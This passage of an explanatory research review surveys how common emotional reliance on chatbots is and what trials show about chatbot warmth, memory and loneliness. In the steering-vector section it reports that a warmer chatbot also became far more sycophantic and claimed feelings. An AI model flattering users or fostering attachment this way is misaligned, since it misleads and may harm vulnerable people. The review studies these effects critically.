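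Many of the records were too short to show how such a pattern develops. The team first considered transcripts from 130 people, of whom 63 had usable timestamps. The median chat history among those 63 spanned 0.1 days, or a few hours, though a few very long histories raised the average to 92 days. The researchers also tested whether open-source language models could find the behaviours automatically. The models did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one configuration. This is a generous standard, because someone using the models on new chats would have to pick a configuration beforehand.

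### What companies count

Few outside researchers can study chatbot conversations on a large scale, because the conversations are private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that uses court documents and simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court documents give a lot of detail about cases that ended in alleged harm, but they leave out users who had good experiences. Researchers largely depend on the companies for counts that cover ordinary users.

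*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, reported OpenAI's first large count of emotional reliance. The team used language models to classify more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, so that no person had to read them. Each model received a conversation and a question, such as whether the user showed signs of loneliness or dependence, and returned a yes or no. The team also surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT, and the project included a randomised trial that scored dependence by questionnaire.

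Emotional signs were uncommon overall, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of them, so an average across all users is a poor guide to the people of most concern. A classifier also analyzes only what a person types, so it would miss someone who asks for a recipe every evening out of loneliness, and it might flag a novelist drafting a love letter.

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that 2.9% of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were for emotional or psychological needs, including coaching, counselling, relationship advice, companionship and romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. The 2.9% includes people seeking advice on a difficult conversation with a manager, many of whom would not think of themselves as relying on Claude emotionally.

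In October 2025 OpenAI published a narrower estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is much closer to problematic use than to emotional reliance as such. The company said at about the same time that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so

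0.15% of 800 million = 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

About 1.2 million users show the signs each week, which is a tiny share of all users but more people than live in most cities. The yearly total can't be calculated from the weekly figure alone. It is also about 1.2 million if the same users show the signs every week, but several times higher if many of them do so only during a bad month.

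### Why rare cases are hard to detect

A company that wanted to help these users would first have to find them. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of people who really are heavily attached, and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Those error rates are invented, and quite good. In a group of 100,000 users with OpenAI's 0.15%, the result would be:

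| | Heavily attached | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |

share of flags that are correct = 135 ÷ 1,134 ≈ 12%

Nearly nine out of ten flagged users would not be heavily attached. The detector would wrongly flag only 1% of unaffected users, but there are so many of them that these false flags would far outnumber the 135 correct ones. On a companion app where 10% of users were heavily attached, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

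False alarms also distort estimates of how common heavy attachment is. Counting every user the detector flagged would put the share of heavily attached users at 1.13%, over seven times the true share. If OpenAI's 0.15% were simply a count of flagged users, the false alarm rate behind it could hardly be above 0.15%. But even with a false alarm rate of 0.1% and 90% sensitivity, the true share would be about 0.056%, or roughly 445,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers considerably.

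### What people say in surveys

Surveys produce much larger figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI in the past year for emotional purposes, including emotional support, companionship and social interaction. 4% did so daily. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent surveys in which 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among US teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

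Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (covered by 404 Media in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In another study, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health (covered by Gawel in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, 2026).

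| Who or what was counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 22, 16 countries | Asked AI for advice | 68% |
| People aged 15 to 22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| UK adults | Any emotional use in the past year | 33% |
| Adult users of generative AI | Help with mental health | Nearly a third |
| US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| UK adults | Emotional use every day | 4% |
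| US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Claude conversations | Emotional or psychological need | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT messages | Possible heightened attachment | 0.03% |

Estimates depend heavily on the question asked, even within one sample, as Gallup's two figures show. They also depend on whether the percentage is of all adults or only of AI users. If half of all adults used generative AI, a third of users would be only a sixth of adults. The UK question covers a full year and mentions social interaction, so it would count someone who chatted with a voice assistant just once that year.

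The survey figures and the company figures look contradictory, but they can describe the same behaviour. Imagine 100 users who each have ten conversations a week, 1,000 in all. Four of them have an emotional conversation every day, and another 29 have one a month. In a survey, 33% would report emotional use in the past year and 4% would report it daily, exactly as in the UK. On the company's servers,

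emotional conversations a week = 4 × 7 + 29 × 12 ÷ 52 ≈ 35

which is 3.5% of the total, close to Anthropic's 2.9%. Four people account for about 80% of those conversations, in line with the concentration that Phang and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that real users behave like the imaginary ones, since UK adults and Claude users are different groups. But a reader who sees "one in three" in one headline and "3%" in another needn't conclude that either is wrong.

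People may also misreport their use of chatbots for emotional support. Some would be embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they confide in a chatbot, and others would not think of it as emotional support. Lindahl notes that many people who start with a general-purpose tool come to use it for social and emotional support within days, often unintentionally. Someone who opened ChatGPT to fix a cover letter and ended up discussing her fear of unemployment might say in a survey that she doesn't use it for emotional support, but a classifier would count the conversation.

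None of the percentages above 1% measures emotional dependence. Estimating that would require asking a representative sample whether they feel a need for the system and distress without it. The affective bonding study included questions about distress, but it used quotas to recruit enough people of each type. The 70% of its participants who saw AI as at least a confidant therefore can't be used to estimate the share among chatbot users in general.

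### Who scores highest

In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment, a tendency to anthropomorphise, and seeing the AI as warm and reliable. Compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem, and was more common among younger people and men. Many of the samples were made up of students, so the age finding is mostly based on comparisons among people who are all fairly young.

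Anxious attachment is a tendency to worry about rejection. Dolan describes a study in which people with more of it reported more problematic chatbot use. This link was partly associated with a stronger emotional bond with the AI, and it was stronger among people who tended to see AI as human-like. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* adds that participants filled in online questionnaires, which included statements such as "I think AI is alive" and questions about failed attempts to cut back. A companion that never rejects anyone may plausibly appeal to people who fear rejection. Some of the correlation could also arise because people who readily admit to worries about their relationships may also readily admit to worries about their chatbot use.

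Among people with an emotional bond in the Chinese study, users of role-play or companion apps scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than users of general-purpose assistants, so a typical companion-app user scored higher than about 68% of assistant users. People who want a bond may choose those apps in the first place. Men and women had similar total scores, although men were somewhat more inclined to regard the relationship as real. Scores did not differ significantly between people with and without a partner, which is some evidence against the idea that AI bonds mainly substitute for a missing relationship.

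Distress is a clearer marker of who seeks support. In the study that Gawel reports, almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress had turned to AI for help, compared with nearly a third of users overall. People who bring their troubles to a chatbot are therefore, on average, more distressed than its other users. One would expect the same of any source of help, including doctors, and it doesn't imply that AI caused the distress.

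In Gallup's study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but researchers need to follow people over time to find out which comes first. Most of these users still had close friends. About 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. The 7% without such a friendship could account for at most 7 of those 33 percentage points, so at least 79% of the young people who had used AI as a companion also had a strong in-person friendship.

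## Does a chatbot's manner make people attached to it?

People who already want a bond may choose warm, chatty chatbots, so a survey can't show whether a chatbot's manner creates attachment. Two research teams tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behaved differently and following them for about a month.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to receive daily prompts on either personal or non-personal topics, or to talk about whatever they liked. This gave nine groups of about 109 people.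 Questionnaires at the start and end measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported effects of both voice and topic. Participants were less lonely on average after the four weeks, especially if they had used the engaging voice, and socialising declined less among those with non-personal topics. In October 2025, Fang and colleagues revised the paper and added "Extended" to its title. The new abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although the conversations differed between groups.

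Other researchers still cite the earlier result. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which appeared nine months after the revision, reports that the trial found that mode and conversation type influenced emotional dependence and problematic use.

OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4o system card that a human-like voice might encourage people to treat the model as human. The trial gives no clear evidence that such a voice makes people dependent within a month, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 327 people in each mode, it would usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations but could easily miss one of 0.1.

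### People who chatted more

The revised abstract still reports that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, describes a similar correlation between very high use and self-reported dependence, both in the trial and among ChatGPT's ordinary users.

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would be. Suppose two women start the month equally lonely, and one goes through a breakup in the second week. She talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every night and ends the month lonelier than the other woman. The breakup could explain both the chatting and the loneliness, even if the chatting helped her.

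Critics raised this problem in a published commentary on the first version. They also objected that the researchers had analysed people's final scores rather than how much each person had changed. In their example, a man's loneliness falls from 32, the highest possible score, to 22. Despite this large improvement, he ends the month lonelier than most participants, so if he chatted often, his chatting could appear harmful.

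This second objection is weaker than the first. The analysis adjusted for starting scores, so it already allowed for a very lonely man finishing lonelier than average. Analysing the change would not solve the main problem either, because the woman's loneliness rose during the month but her chatting may not have caused the rise. The critics also suggested randomly assigning people different amounts of chatting, which would solve it.

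The critics added that the effects were tiny. The largest topic effect they examined corresponded to a correlation of about 0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation between people. In the first version, participants were asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.32 minutes, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. This doesn't suggest that people found it hard to stop, but we can't infer much from it about someone who spends whole evenings with a chatbot. The critics themselves warned against treating a lack of clear evidence of harm as proof of safety.

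### Whom people want to talk to next

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined a different outcome for the same 981 people. Before and after the 28 days, participants had said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Topic may therefore affect whom people want to confide in even if it has no clear effect on their dependence scores. However, people with open-ended chats chose how personal to be, so their growing preference for AI may have come before the personal conversations.

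Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments with a single five-minute conversation. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. The table shows the share who preferred AI. The percentages in the first column were calculated for this report from the group sizes.

| Conversation partner | Preferred AI before | Preferred AI afterwards |
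|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these choices are path-dependent, meaning that talking to one kind of partner makes people more likely to choose that kind again. But most of the final gap came from people who had talked to a human. A short conversation with a stranger made strangers more appealing as partners, while a conversation with an AI barely changed the overall preference for AI.

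*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that a month of routine AI conversation can change where people look for support, even without any special emotional design. If that is right, a chatbot doesn't need an especially warm manner to change people's preferences. But the word "dependence" in the paper's title overstates this evidence, because a person can prefer to confide in a chatbot without needing it.

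### A dial for warmth

A second trial tested manner much more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. At one end it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, talked about itself and showed personal investment in the user, while at the other it was formal and distant. Several of the researchers, including Kirk, work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute.

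They could have given the chatbot written instructions to be friendly, but users can talk a chatbot out of such instructions. They changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next piece of text. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

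new activations = h + λv

Here h stands for the model's own activations, v for the steering vector, and λ (lambda) for the dose. In a toy example with two numbers, let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.4, −0.2). A dose of 0.5 gives (2.2, 0.9), and a dose of −1 gives (1.6, 1.2). A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

To find a suitable v, the team used about 16,000 examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. For each example, a candidate vector receives a score:

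score = log(chance of the warm reply with v ÷ chance without v) − log(chance of the cold reply with v ÷ chance without v)

If adding v doubles the chance of the warm reply and halves the chance of the cold one, the score is log 2 − log ½ ≈ 1.39, using natural logarithms. A vector that changes neither chance scores 0. Training adjusted v so that adding it favoured warm replies and subtracting it favoured cold ones.

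The model was Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal numbers researchers can access. When simulated users asked it to change its style, for example to talk like a close friend, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The same requests lowered the warmth of models that relied on written instructions by about four points. In a preliminary study of 297 people, higher doses of steering made the chatbot seem steadily warmer without making its replies much less coherent.

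However, the vector also increased sycophancy, which rose in automated tests from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but participants with a warm model probably also had a more agreeable one. If they grew attached, it might have been because the chatbot agreed with them rather than because it claimed to have feelings.

### Two trials, one month

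Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults for the main trial. The AI Security Institute's figures on emotional uses of AI appear to come from the same people. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. About 400 people received each dose.

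Another 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot and answered more questions a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the two trials are weaker than comparisons within either one.

The main analysis compared the two warm doses with the two cold ones. Participants gave most ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows differences in points, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

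| Rating | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus policy topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warm models also raised separation distress by 6.0 points, measured by agreement with one statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

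The chatbot's manner therefore had a small effect on attachment, and it affected how understood participants felt far more than how much they relied on the chatbot. Topic affected reliance more than manner did, but the questions about reliance may exaggerate the effect of topic. One asked whether participants wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and another asked whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Someone who spent the week discussing her career with the chatbot has more reason to agree with these than someone who spent it debating policy.

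These differences also don't show how much a warm chatbot's effect differs from an ordinary one's. The comparison left out the unsteered model, and some of each difference may come from the cold models putting people off.

### Liking it less, missing it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may keep craving cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar gap between liking and wanting over four weeks of chatbot conversations.

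In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from first session to last,

fall for warm models = 19 × 0.17 ≈ 3.2 points

rise for cold models = 19 × 0.19 ≈ 3.6 points

Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people coming to like a chatbot that had seemed dull at first. The decline in liking was real but small, about 3 points on a 100-point scale. It still matters for developers who train models on people's immediate preferences, because users' first impressions overstated how much they would prefer a warm chatbot after a month.

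Separation distress went the other way. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week for everyone, and slightly faster at higher doses. The extra rise was 0.61 points a week for each unit of dose, so the difference between the warmest and coldest models grew by

2 × 0.61 × 3 ≈ 3.7 points

over the three weeks between the first and last measurements. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was also a little faster with warm models.

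Most of the rise in distress occurred in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. In earlier weeks, the statement that the week's conversations were over implied that more would follow on Monday. In the last week it described a permanent ending, so higher scores may reflect that ending more than a bond that had been growing throughout the trial. The trial also paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed it, so some may have been sad to lose a pleasant, paid routine. But everyone received the same pay, so pay can't easily explain why distress was higher with warm models.

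Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, so a warmer model did not always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the uncanny valley, the discomfort that people may feel when a robot looks almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a dose of 0.28. That is closer to 0.5, where attachment peaked, than to any of the other four doses tested, but the estimate relies on another AI model's ratings of single replies.

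### Saying goodbye

The main trial ended with a test of whether people would act on their feelings, which questionnaires can't show. The researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Forty-four per cent chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once.

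A goodbye can be ordinary politeness or curiosity, and the single-session trial helps to show how much of the 44% this might explain. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so

odds after a month = 0.44 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.79

odds after one session ≈ 0.79 ÷ 2.02 ≈ 0.39

which is a chance of about 28%. More than a quarter of people would apparently say goodbye to a chatbot they had met once. The additional 16 percentage points fit the idea that a month of contact creates some attachment, with the reservation that chance did not assign people to the two trials.

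The goodbyes are weaker evidence about the effect of manner. On average, people with warm and cold models did not differ significantly in how often they said goodbye, because goodbyes were common both at a dose of 0.5 and at the coldest dose. Of those who said goodbye at the coldest dose, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

### Friend, tool or conscious being

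Manner had its largest reported effect on how people saw the chatbot. On average, participants saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but those with warm models placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend". This difference was present after the first week and stayed roughly constant.

Kirk and colleagues asked separately whether AI assistants seem conscious and whether they really are. Warm models raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11.0 points and belief that it really is conscious by 4.9 points. The belief measure included whether AI can feel emotions or pain. Most participants still did not think AI was conscious. A month after a single session with a warm model, the difference in belief was only 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The questions concerned AI assistants in general, so weeks with one friendly chatbot seem to have influenced what people believed about other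 systems too.

An average shift of 4.9 points could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less sure that AI feels nothing, or that a few people changed their minds completely.

Feeling closer to the chatbot did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Warm models improved mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end of the month, emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) was the same with warm and cold models, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.10. Kirk's intervals suggest that any average effect of manner on emotional or social health over a month is small. Guingrich and Graziano also found no significant social benefit or harm in their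 much smaller Replika trial.

Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The emotional group finished no worse than people who had only one session, while the policy group finished a little better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more beneficial without doing direct harm.

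### One person in 23

Averages can hide people who react strongly. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month, and sorted people into four groups.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency formation, since these people missed the AI more while liking it less. To express the effect of a warm manner, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine:

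number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

One extra person in every 23 showed the pattern because the model was warm rather than cold, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with warm models and about 21% with cold ones showed it. Most people who showed it with a warm model would probably have done so with a cold one too.

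Emotional topics alone also gave a figure of 23. The figure fell to 11 when a warm model and emotional topics were compared with a cold model and policy debates, which implies roughly 27% and 18%, respectively. The pairing of a warm model with emotional topics most resembles a companion app.

The estimate of 11 has stronger statistical support than the first estimate of 23. The team used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and therefore need less evidence to reach significance. The probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one by chance alone was 2.5% for warm models and 0.2% for the combination. The more common two-sided test would roughly double these figures, putting the result for warm models at about 5%, the customary limit for significance.

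The sorting is also rather crude. It groups a participant whose liking falls by one point with one whose liking falls sharply, as long as both become sadder about the conversations ending. Researchers measured separation distress only four times, and it rose for most people in the final week, so about 68% of participants counted as wanting the AI more.

### Is it dependence?

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) used the phrase "addiction-like patterns" for people seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen works at the AI Security Institute, as do some of Kirk's team. Kirk and colleagues are more careful in their paper, noting that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm and suggesting that their results may better fit displacement, where chatting takes time from healthier activities.

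The more cautious interpretation is better supported. In addiction research, wanting means a drive to seek something out, but the main measure here was sadness at an ending, which people can feel even when they leave a job that had begun to bore them. The protocol also fixed the length and number of sessions, so participants couldn't chat until dawn or try and fail to cut down. The trial therefore couldn't detect problematic use, however strong people's urges were.

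Participants' stated intentions are a closer measure of wanting. Those with warm models thought they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no significant effect on this a month later. This is evidence that repeated contact with a warm chatbot can make people want more, although people often don't do what they expect to do. To test this properly, researchers could give participants free access after a trial and record who comes back.

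The results may not fully apply to today's chatbots. The trial ran in spring 2025 on Llama-3.1-70B, which was already much smaller than the leading systems. A more capable model might hold people's interest for longer, or it might be warm while making fewer of the implausible claims that seem to have put people off at the highest dose. The researchers also paid ordinary adults to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot, and people who seek out a companion when they are desperate might react quite differently.

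### What memory adds

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people become more attached to a chatbot that remembers past conversations. They gave half the participants a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier chats, including facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, and advice the chatbot had given.

When participants were asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful the chatbot seemed, or on emotional and social health, and it left attachment mostly unchanged. But it made the chatbot seem 3.0 points more like a friend and raised the impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points.

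Warmth may have partly made up for a lack of memory. Among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with warm models rated theirs 13.2 points higher for personalisation. Flattery had a similar effect in Lee's experiment with investment predictions.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind later checked the result with another model and a different kind of conversation. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of previous sessions, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality, and a third's had no personal information. Both personalised groups noticed the difference, rating their chatbot 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher for personalisation than the third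 group did.

Closeness to the chatbot increased from day to day at the same rate in all three groups. Estimated average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire profile and 4.16 with neither. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every group talked to a chatbot each day, so the study had no comparison group with fewer sessions.

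Their result may not contradict Kirk's finding that people felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues first asked about this at the end of the first week, and Akbulut's study would have been over by then. Closeness could grow over the first few days and fade later. The two teams also used different models and asked different questions.

Both personalised groups were initially slightly less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel presumptuous if it seems to know too much too soon. That can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had been given the same instructions on how to personalise, and these may have changed how it gave advice.

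People may tell a chatbot with memory more about themselves without noticing. The groups did not differ in how personal they thought their conversations had been. But when the researchers used software to count pieces of personal information in the messages, disclosures grew faster over the five days in the group whose chatbot had memory. That group averaged 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 among people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference in growth was significant.

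## Does using chatbots leave people less lonely or more?

People usually feel less lonely after a few minutes with a companion chatbot. Most studies of use over weeks and months, however, have found either no lasting benefit for the average user or slightly more loneliness. The month-long trials that varied a chatbot's manner can't settle the question, because they mostly compared one chatbot with another, and Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the conditions they assigned. To learn whether chatbots help lonely people, researchers have to compare chatbot use with human company, another activity, or no chatbot.

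### Fifteen minutes of company

Loneliness is the unpleasant sense of having less social connection than one wants. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could relieve it immediately. The researchers randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with an AI that posed as a human, and the researchers analysed only the 37% of this group who believed it. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

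| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they thought was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, but whether it did better than YouTube is less clear. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant after the AI chat but not after YouTube, yet the two drops differed by less than four points, and both groups were small. Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, because 15 minutes without a phone, a pet or company made people lonelier, so most activities would look good by comparison.

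The table includes only 227 of the 601 recruits. The researchers excluded about half of all recruits because they failed a comprehension question, apparently because its wording confused them. The results were similar when these people were included.

A later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives better evidence about why the chats helped. All 1,381 participants used the same model, GPT-4, but its instructions varied between groups. A caring companion called Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that gave no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1, and a bot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect. People felt far more heard by Jessie (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25) or the limited bot (12). In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for much more of Jessie's advantage than how competently the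 chatbot handled the conversation.

The team also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day with a companion that remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions each day. Chatting lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, or by 0.20 standard deviations. This was a slightly larger drop than a separate group predicted when asked to imagine the same week.

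The relief did not build up over the week, however. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and the average score among people without a chatbot went from 37.1 on day 2 to 33.1 on day 5. Chatbot users therefore began each daily session about as lonely as everyone else and felt better for a while, but the relief was gone by the next day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes the benefit as immediate but not lasting.

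### A chatbot or a fellow student

Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran a two-week experiment to see whether chatbots provide lasting relief from loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal entry did.

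In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) explains that the team designed the chatbot, named Sam, around principles from research on relationships. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. UBC suggests that having someone to care for may relieve loneliness as much as being cared for.

A simpler explanation is that the students with a human partner had gained a possible friend, someone they could look for in a lecture or have coffee with after the study. De Freitas's online workers met an anonymous stranger once and had no prospect of friendship, which may be why a human did no better than an AI in that experiment. De Freitas objects that the paired students had also met briefly face to face before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. Both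 are fair criticisms of the trial as a test of AI against human conversation, but they matter less to a university deciding whether to offer new students a chatbot or a texting partner, because a brief meeting is easy to arrange.

Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that the students were not very lonely at the start. That left less room for improvement, but it doesn't explain why a human partner helped and the chatbot didn't. Sam briefly lifted students' mood. Li told 404 Media that people say they feel better when researchers ask them right after a chat, so the trial agrees with De Freitas's experiments on the immediate effect.

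### Twelve thousand people for a month

The largest trial found that regular chatting with AI made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Those who chatted also became less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group found their conversations pleasant. The chatbot group also spent less time with friends and family in person.

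Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the instruction to chat caused the change. But a trial of this size can detect effects too small for anyone to notice in daily life. If everyone finished and each group had about 6,180 people, then

smallest significant difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 ÷ 6,180) ≈ 0.035 standard deviations

That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The same formula gives about 0.31 for the 155 people in Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial of Replika, which found no significant effect on loneliness. So the two results are compatible if the harm is real but small.

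It is also uncertain whether the AI caused the harm. People in the chatbot group had to talk about their personal lives every day for a month, while the others had no comparable task. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might prolong rumination, or repeatedly going over the same troubles, but keeping a diary could do that too. The UBC trial did include a writing task, but a sentence a day is hardly enough to prolong rumination. It would have helped if the French study had included a third group that spent the same time writing about themselves.

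### Following people for a year

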